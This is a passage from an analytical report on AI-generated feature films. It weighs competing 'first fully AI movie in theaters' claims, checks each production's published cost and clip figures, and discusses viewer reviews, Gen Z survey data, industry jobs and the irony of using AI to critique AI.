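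The New York showing matters more. It was in June at Metro Private Cinema, according to *The AI Movie 'Hell Grind' Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026), an unsigned article by someone who attended. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, spoke to the audience. The article doesn't mention ticket sales, and the venue rents out private rooms, so the showing was almost certainly for invited guests. If Higgsfield did sell tickets to the public, *Hell Grind* would have passed all four tests six months before London's film opened.

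The company used a similar setting in London, a hotel's private cinema, where Barlow saw the film as its guest (*I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, 2026). The film was also shown in Moscow. Alperina (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that distributors there were interested but had not committed to a release.

Alperina also mentions a film about Genghis Khan that had already played in Russian cinemas, where its promoters presented it as the first AI-made feature. Takahashi's claim about the "first AI film to come to theaters" isn't limited to one country, so the Genghis Khan film may be a counterexample.

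### The figures for *Hell Grind*

Higgsfield says that 15 directors, camera specialists and editors made the film in 14 days for less than $500,000. Computing accounted for $400,000 of that, according to NewKerala's *World's First AI Film 'Hell Grind' Premieres at Cannes 2026* (2026). If the other $100,000 all went on wages, each person earned about $475 a day, which is believable. But the company had an obvious interest in making the process look quick and cheap. Bleasdale couldn't tell whether the two weeks included writing the script, and he found nobody credited on the film in the industry database IMDbPro.

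The first episode, about 25 minutes long, used 16,181 generated clips to produce 253 finished shots, according to Higgsfield figures that The A.V. Club reported from the Journal's article. That is an average of about 64 clips per shot, though the crew probably needed far fewer for an empty street than for a fight.

The other published figures don't fit together well. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds, so the first episode alone would have required 67 hours of generated video. *The AI Movie 'Hell Grind' Made Me Feel Something Real* gives about 100 hours for the whole film, which leaves only 33 hours for the remaining 70 minutes of the film. At the first episode's rate, the crew would have generated about 61,500 clips, or 256 hours. The crew may have become much more efficient, or many clips may have been shorter than 15 seconds. At an average of six seconds, 61,500 clips would total about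 100 hours.

The prompt figures are also hard to take literally. The prompts averaged 3,000 words, so 16,181 separate prompts would contain about 48.5 million words. Fifteen people would each have had to write 231,000 words a day for two weeks. The crew must have reused most of the text from one attempt to the next, made several clips from each prompt, or had software write the prompts.

Even so, the figures are a useful comparison for London's film. Higgsfield may have generated as many as 162 seconds of video for every second it kept in the first episode. London's crew started from prepared stills, which probably reduced the waste, but the video bill could still have been well above an estimate based on 10 or 50 seconds generated for each second kept.

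### *Dreams of Violets* at Tribeca

*Dreams of Violets* is the clearest counterexample to the broad versions of the claim. Ash and Pooya Koosha, brothers who left Iran in 2009, made the 75-minute drama about the Iranian government's killing of protesters in January 2026. According to their company Fountain 0's announcement, *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), every image and person in the film is AI-generated. The film was due to premiere at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 10 June, in an AMC cinema, and anyone could buy a ticket on the festival's website.

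A critic for The A.V. Club attended the screening and described the excitement outside the cinema and at the discussion on stage in *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to*. *Dreams of Violets* therefore passed all four tests almost six months before *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened. The screening was in a cinema belonging to the chain that had refused the short *Thanksgiving Day* in February, although the festival had chosen *Dreams of Violets*.

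Fountain 0 also claimed to be first, but with more qualifications than London's publicity. It called *Dreams of Violets* the first feature-length, live-action, completely AI-generated film that a major festival had accepted. "Live-action" is an odd description of a film made without a camera, and seems to mean only that the pictures look like photography. The two companies use similar technology, but Saatchi calls London's film animation.

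Ash Koosha made the film at night over two months while keeping a day job, and his brother handled the finishing work. They put the cost at less than $2,000, or about $27 per finished minute. *Hell Grind* cost up to $5,300 a minute, nearly 200 times as much.

The low figure is possible only if cost is defined narrowly. At Veo 3's price of 40 cents a second, 75 minutes of video would cost $1,800 even if the first attempt at every shot were perfect. The brothers must have found cheaper models, paid for subscriptions instead of individual clips, or left something out. They do seem to have left out their own time. If Ash Koosha worked four hours a night for 60 nights, his labour at $25 an hour would be worth $6,000, three times the stated budget. The brothers also used tools they had already developed, which the announcement doesn't price.

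### *Odysseus: The Fall*

Ash Koosha's next film, *Odysseus: The Fall*, came out in July 2026. He made the 135-minute retelling of Homer part-time over three months, based the hero's face on his own and used human voices, according to The A.V. Club. Viewers could rent it for $10.

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* very probably had no cinema run. The reports mention only the rental. Koosha timed the release to coincide with Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* and said he hoped his version would bring people to cinemas to see Nolan's film and compare the two. If his own film had been playing in cinemas, he would almost certainly have mentioned it.

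| Film | Length | Team | Time | Cost | Showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL shorts | Five shorts | More than 50 people | 12 weeks | Not public | Chinese Theatre, Hollywood, then streaming |
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 people | 14 days | Under $500,000 | Cannes market; private cinemas in New York and London; Moscow |
| *Dreams of Violets* | 75 minutes | Two brothers | Two months | Under $2,000 | Tribeca Festival, New York |
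| *Odysseus: The Fall* | 135 minutes | Ash Koosha and voice actors | Three months, part-time | Not public | Online rental; no known cinema run |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | 107 minutes | About 31 people | One year | Not public | One Los Angeles cinema from 4 December |

London's film took by far the longest to make. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each maker decided what to count, but differences in counting can't explain the gap between one year and 14 days.

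### Which wording holds

*Dreams of Violets* was a fully AI-generated feature and screened in an American cinema, so Stereogum's headline is wrong. Takahashi's wording is wrong for the same reason, unless "come to theaters" means more than a festival showing. The CBS News headline ("first-ever fully AI movie") and The Hollywood Reporter's ("First Fully AI Movie In Theaters") are also too broad.

Cheng's version is more defensible because it refers to a "theatrical release", which normally means that a cinema sells tickets for a run of the film as part of its regular programme. A week at the NoHo 7 qualifies, although it is a very small release. A festival premiere does not. None of the earlier films discussed here is known to have had such a run in the United States.

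This doesn't prove that none did. Anyone with a finished film and some money can rent a screen for a week, and few people outside the neighbourhood would hear about it. One film that would need checking is *The Great Reset*, an AI-generated thriller about a technological apocalypse. theGeek's *AI Apocalypse Thriller "The Great Reset" Secures Distribution* reports that its distributor took it to the Berlin film market early in 2026, hoping for a wide cinema release. It is unclear whether the film got one.

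CBS News and The Hollywood Reporter both add "major", but CBS News applies it to the release and The Hollywood Reporter to the film. CBS News's description was premature, but it could become correct on 22 January if the big chains take part and no other AI feature has a major release first. The Hollywood Reporter's is easier to accept, because London spent a year on the film with a full crew, had a large following and cast a famous singer. *Hell Grind* was arguably the best-known AI feature in June, but Higgsfield showed it to guests and didn't release it in American cinemas.

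The Hollywood Reporter's wording is therefore the best of the five, mostly because it includes "as far as anyone can tell". If we leave out "major", whose meaning is debatable, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is probably the first fully AI-generated feature to have a regular run in a US cinema.

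## Reactions of viewers, critics and film workers

Most people who had commented publicly on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* by 6 December 2026 had probably not seen it. Before the opening, only the makers and perhaps some Academy members at advance screenings could have watched the whole film. For the next two days, everybody else could see it only at one cinema in North Hollywood. Much of the argument is therefore about AI-generated films in general, or about a trailer and one short clip.

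| Who reacted | Date | What they had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Stereogum | 5 November | The trailer, a clip of Grimes's character and the publicity |
| mxdwn Movies and Cheng | 5 November | Some or all of the same material |
| The Academy's Animation Branch | By 23 November | Not public, but probably at least part of the film |
| Steven Zeitchik of The Hollywood Reporter | 4 December | Not known |
| Three reviewers on Rotten Tomatoes | By 6 December | The whole film, if they really attended |

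### The idea of an AI-generated feature

The music site Stereogum was especially scornful when the makers announced Grimes's casting. Its headline began "Of Course Grimes Is In", mocking how predictable her involvement was. The joke is fair given her long interest in AI, but it has little to do with the film.

The article also complained that "various moneyed interests" still think people want to watch AI-generated films, despite "overwhelming evidence to the contrary". The only evidence it mentions is Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon, which used some AI and was panned by critics at Cannes earlier in the year. Critics' reactions to one film don't show what audiences want. London's popularity online suggests that some people do want to watch AI-generated work, although Stereogum may still be right about features that people have to pay for.

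Other journalists were milder. mxdwn Movies reported that Grimes would make a cameo, "completely generated of course". Cheng called the film a possible test case for how receptive audiences are to AI-generated films, and thought its open use of the AI label was a risk because critics dismiss most such work as slop, or careless, low-quality material. Cheng's approach seems the most sensible for someone writing a month before the opening. A single cinema is a poor test, though, so we will have to wait until January to learn how receptive audiences are.

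### The trailer and the clip

Tom Breihan of Stereogum called the trailer "utterly incomprehensible" and wanted to call in sick and lie down after watching it. The publicity's description of Grimes's character, which mentions dreamspools and a Substrate Migration Protocol, had a similar effect on him. After seeing the clip, he asked sarcastically whether AI had enhanced Grimes's acting or she was "just that good". Dellinger's remark about adding her with a couple of prompts was also a reaction to the publicity, not the finished film.

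Breihan has a point about the names, because London's followers have had years to learn the vocabulary of his universe, while a newcomer meets all of it at once. This matters for the January release, because the film probably can't make money from existing fans alone. A confusing trailer doesn't prove the film is confusing, since a trailer for an anthology has to jump between several stories and a feature can spend longer on each.

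The trailer's millions of views don't show whether people liked it, because someone who played it on Stereogum's page to see how bad it was counts the same as a fan. In 2021 YouTube stopped showing the public how many people dislike a video, so there is no simple way to compare the two groups. Comments on London's own accounts aren't a good substitute, because most commenters there already follow him.

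### The first audience reviews

By 6 December, a few viewers had posted reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. Camp quotes three of them and describes the response as mixed.

One reviewer wrote, "Boring, bad visuals, poor script writing, absence of logic." Another called the film "Bold, unsettling, and deeply resonant" and praised the voice actors and the effort behind each character and scene. The third, who claims to love AI content, thought the film "looked mostly beautiful" but found the story so weak that it was hard to stay awake.

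The third review is the most useful because hostility to AI can't explain its criticism. The reviewer wanted to like the film and liked its images, but was still bored. Two of the three reviewers found the film boring and badly written, while opinions of the images are more favourable.

AI made the pictures and people wrote the script, so the complaints are largely about the human contribution. If other viewers agree, this will be awkward for Fable, because Saatchi's pitch to cinemas relies on the narrative being "human-made". A weak story would not be very surprising. London became popular by inventing a world, and a short video can succeed with a strange place and one good idea, but a story of nearly half an hour has to make the audience care what happens next.

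The pictures could still have contributed to the boredom. If a character's face doesn't show small changes of feeling, a decent scene may seem flat, and viewers may blame the script because they can't easily tell what caused the problem.

Saatchi has said he is excited for people to "be moved emotionally in the cinema", and the film moved one of the three in this way.

### Why three reviews show so little

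Even three viewers picked at random would tell us almost nothing about how the whole audience received the film. If half the audience liked it, the chance that exactly one of the three did is 37.5%. If only a fifth liked it, the chance is 38.4%. One favourable review out of three is therefore about as likely for a film that divides its audience as for one that most people dislike.

These reviewers were not a random sample, because people decide for themselves whether to write. Suppose 600 people saw the film, and 60 loved it, 60 hated it and 480 thought it was all right. If one in ten of those with strong feelings posted a review, but only one in a hundred of the others did, the site would get about 17 reviews. Twelve would be from people who loved or hated the film, although they made up only a fifth of the audience. Someone reading the reviews would think the film had split opinion sharply,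 when most viewers had found it acceptable.

AI makes this problem worse because supporters and opponents of the technology both have a reason to post that has nothing to do with the stories. Some of the first cinema viewers also very likely knew someone on the crew. Camp's selection may have had an effect too, since a journalist illustrating a mixed response will naturally look for one bad review, one good one and one in between.

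The three reviewers may not have seen the film, as Camp acknowledges. Rotten Tomatoes can mark a review as verified when it has evidence that the writer bought a ticket, but Camp doesn't say whether any of these reviews was verified. The third reviewer mentions feeling sleepy "in a theater", and the second mentions the voice actors. These details make it a little more likely that they saw the film, but anyone who had seen the trailer and read an article could have written them.

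The reviewers must have come from a small audience. If the cinema used a 100-seat room four times a day, at most 800 people saw the film on Friday and Saturday. The number of reviews and the average score will mean more after 22 January, when more people outside Los Angeles can see the film, although reviewers will still be self-selected.

### No professional reviews yet

Camp found no reviews of the film by professional critics on 6 December and expects them with the wide release. The lack of reviews isn't necessarily a bad sign, because many publications wait until most of their readers can buy a ticket. Fable may also prefer reviews to appear in January, when they could help sell the film across the country.

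Critics have mostly been unkind to similar films. The A.V. Club called *Dreams of Violets* an "AI snuff film" in a headline, and the headline of Bleasdale's article referred to the "sheer hell" of *Hell Grind*, although another viewer said *Hell Grind* made them feel something real. London's film was in production much longer than either, and its human voices may help. Even so, mixed to poor reviews seem more likely than good ones, given that history and the early complaints about the story.

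Reviews would be useful for describing the film as well as judging it. The three comments on Rotten Tomatoes don't cover which of the four stories works best, how convincing the faces look on a big screen, or whether the preacher is meant to be taken seriously.

### What young people say about AI in films

*Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) reported on 19 November that members of Gen Z, roughly those born between 1997 and 2012, use AI themselves but often oppose it in entertainment. The research firm NRG surveyed people for the article.

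According to *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, the Russian site Фильм Про's summary of the article, nearly two-thirds of the Gen Z respondents thought using AI to create main characters was unacceptable. They were also very suspicious of AI in posters and trailers. But 39%, a higher share than among millennials or Gen X, had some interest in films with AI elements and accepted AI in areas such as special effects and colour correction.

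On this question, the older groups were less interested than young people, although articles about young people's resistance to AI can give the impression that their parents are more open to it. Фильм Про calls this a paradox. Young people may just have stronger opinions in both directions, or they may distinguish more carefully between using AI for an effect and using it for a character.

London's film belongs to the category they like least. All its main characters are AI-generated, as is every image in its trailer.

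Фильм Про doesn't give the number of people NRG surveyed or the exact wording of the questions, both of which affect how reliable the results are. The 39% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points with 500 randomly chosen Gen Z respondents, and about seven with 200. An error of that size could account for a small difference between generations, but it wouldn't turn a majority of nearly two-thirds into a minority.

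The question's wording could change the result more. People asked about AI creating a main character may picture a live-action film in which software has replaced the star. NRG might have got less negative answers by asking about an animated film with a human script and human voices. Other surveys suggest this distinction matters. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) reported in April that Americans were more often uncomfortable than comfortable with AI in most film and television work, and most uncomfortable with AI actors and screenplays. London's film avoids the objection to AI screenplays completely because its script is human, and the objection to AI actors in part because its voices are human.

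In an earlier survey by NRG and TheWrap, apparently conducted in late 2025, 56% of respondents thought AI "actors" would never be as good as human ones, and 7% thought they already were. The other 37% presumably expected AI actors to catch up eventually or weren't sure. Those who said "never" may have been expressing a belief about what acting is, and better software wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

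Cheng also spoke to Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville who went to see Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August. When the film switched to an animated segment, Rampe noticed that something looked wrong and realised that Roth had used generative AI, which he found "really off-putting". Many people attacked Roth on social media after he admitted using AI.

Rampe's story shows that some viewers can recognise AI pictures without being told, but not how many do, because viewers who noticed nothing would have had no story for a journalist. London's position also differs from Roth's. Nobody who buys a ticket for *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is likely to feel tricked, because AI is the best-known fact about it, and it has no filmed footage to make the generated shots look odd by comparison.

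In explaining young people's distrust, Фильм Про emphasises fear for their jobs. Fred Grinstein of Machine Cinema, a group for people who make films with AI, blames pressure from the industry, arguing that people become suspicious when told to get on board or be left behind. If Grinstein is right, publicity that presents the film as a historic milestone may put off some of the people it is meant to attract.

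### Whether dislike keeps people away

Фильм Про strongly doubts that Gen Z will pay to see a film that could take work away from people their own age. Young people do go to the cinema. Advanced Television's *Gen Z reshaping the modern box office* (2026) cites research by the firm Ampere Analysis, which found early in the year that 61% of American internet users aged 18 to 24 had gone to the cinema in the previous six months, up from 58% in early 2020. The national average was 52%.

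Survey answers are often a poor guide to what people buy. People asked about AI in films give an opinion on a whole category, but when they choose a film they think about the story, the trailer, the price and what their friends want to see. Many people who disapprove of AI characters would probably still watch a big studio film that had one, and they might not notice it.

Stated dislike of AI films is probably a better guide to attendance here than usual, because this film has no famous story and no on-screen star in the ordinary sense, and AI is the main thing most people outside London's following know about it. Those who object can easily choose something else. Stated interest is less reliable, because telling a researcher that an AI film sounds interesting takes no effort, and few of those who say so will go out on a particular weekend to see this one.

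But a small film doesn't need to appeal to a majority. The United States has about 30 million people aged 18 to 24, or about 18 million cinemagoers if 61% of them go in a six-month period. If two-thirds of those refused to see any film with AI-generated characters, six million would be left. The makers would need about 2.4% of them to sell the 142,500 tickets that would cover the lower estimate of the crew's wages. That is still a lot for an unknown film, and many of the six million won't live near a cinema showing it. But the low percentage means that finding the few people who would enjoy his film is a bigger problem for London than the number who dislike AI films.

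Opponents can also affect ticket sales by persuading cinemas not to show the film, as they did with AMC and an AI short in February, and by influencing people who are undecided. According to Advanced Television, Ampere found that 30% of people aged 18 to 24 choose films and television based on social media discussion, compared with 19% of the whole population. Such discussion helped the horror films *Obsession* and *Backrooms*. It could help London too, but an online argument about whether anyone should watch the film would probably help less than thousands of recommendations.

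### Comment from the film industry

CBS News reported that the prospect of doing more with fewer people excites some in Hollywood and terrifies others, according to Inquisitr. Zeitchik, a journalist who covers the industry, told CBS News that the machine may now be "driving the train" and that society must decide where that is acceptable. His remark is about the direction of filmmaking as much as this film. It exaggerates the machine's role in this film, but it is more reasonable as a warning about the industry, because the same models could let a producer skip much of the planning and selection that London's crew did.

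The Animation Branch, the only body of film workers known to have made a formal decision about the film, decided that it wasn't animation under the Academy's rules. That decision didn't assess the film's quality. It isn't clear whether any Hollywood union has commented on the film. SAG-AFTRA's contract rules on digital replicas show its general concerns, but they aren't a position on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The director Daniel Kwan is reportedly a fan of London's work, though this probably refers to the online videos.

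Executives have been more enthusiastic about the technology. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded the animation studio DreamWorks, announced an AI-focused studio in the autumn. TechRadar's *'There is nothing like human'* (1 October) reports that he admitted AI output had been "slop" until very recently but said something had changed in the past couple of months. Katzenberg has a business to promote, so his claim of a sudden improvement needs some caution. If he is right, London's crew made most of the film with the earlier, poorer tools, since they had probably been at work for most of a year by then.

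Investors and sponsors are also funding other AI features. TechRadar reports that *The Gifted*, an AI-generated trailer, won a science fiction competition with a prize of $2.5 million towards making it into a feature. That is slightly more than the highest estimate of what London's crew would have earned at $25 an hour.

The big studios were more hesitant in the spring. In April, Luminate described them as slow and restrictive about AI in production because of copyright worries and continuing talks with the unions. In November, Cheng wrote that they were increasingly using it for effects and for work before and after filming. Lower costs are an obvious attraction, but a studio that has to deal with unions, copyright lawyers and a large general audience has more to lose from an AI feature than London does.

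### Whether the film is slop

London answers people who dismiss the film as machine-made by pointing to the crew's long hours and the human voices and music. This is convincing if "slop" means careless work. Even if London's figures are somewhat generous, the crew worked carefully, preparing an opening picture for each shot, recording actors and rejecting clips over a mistimed glance.

London's defence is much less convincing if "slop" just means bad. Audiences don't have to admire a film because it was hard to make, and large, exhausted crews have made plenty of terrible films. The favourable reviewer on Rotten Tomatoes thinks the effort is visible in the characters and scenes. The reviewer who nearly fell asleep admired the filmmakers' ambition but was still bored. That is a fair response to London's defence, and only the quality of the film could rebut it.

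### Jobs and the human team

London also points to the crew in response to fears that AI will put film workers out of a job, and his argument is fairly good if applied only to this film. He says the method let the team do things that would otherwise be "prohibitively expensive", and few investors would have given a first-time feature director the money for a conventional film full of mutated bodies and giant molluscs. If the film would not otherwise have been made, the production created work for about 31 people without taking work from anyone.

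"Prohibitively expensive" may be too strong, though. *Flow*, a Latvian film about a cat in a flooded world, won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2025. A small team made it over more than five years with free conventional animation software, for about €3.5 million. It has no dialogue, and London's crowded cities and talking characters would have been harder to animate. But *Flow* shows that a small independent team can make an ambitious animated feature without a video model, given enough time.

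The answer fails for the industry as a whole. Animators and effects artists worry less about London than about a studio that sees what 31 people can do and decides it no longer needs 300. If crews shrank that much and each production took as long as before, studios would have to make almost ten times as many films to employ the same number of people. Katzenberg expects lower costs to lead to more films, but a tenfold increase is hard to imagine because audiences have limited time to watch them. New films would also tend to employ different people. A costume maker who lost work would not necessarily be a good prompt writer, and would gain little from someone else being hired.

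### Using AI to criticise AI

The film attacks technology while depending on it, which invites the charge of hypocrisy. According to Inquisitr, London told CBS News that the film is "fairly critical of technology and AI", and that "We're well aware that we're using AI to kind of critique AI". There is good reason to believe that the contradiction is deliberate. Camp notes that London's online videos often satirise society's relationship with technology and AI, so he didn't invent the criticism to protect the feature.

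Even if the contradiction is intentional, whether it is a flaw depends on what the film criticises. If its target is people who trade away their bodies and memories until little of them is left, London can make that point with a video model without doing what he condemns. Satirists have long used the forms they mock, and a television comedy about the emptiness of television isn't hypocritical just because it is on television. If the film's argument is that machines shouldn't replace human creativity, the contradiction is much harder to defend, because a machine produced every image in it.

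The irony could make viewers uncomfortable in a useful way if the film's preacher is right about something, but if he is only a crank shouting in the street, the film can seem self-critical without risking much.

London's reply also doesn't answer a common objection to image and video models, that companies trained them on artists' work without asking. Artists who believe a model learned from their drawings have no reason to feel better because the director recognizes the irony. London could respond by explaining which models he used and what he thinks their makers owe those artists, but he doesn't appear to have done so.
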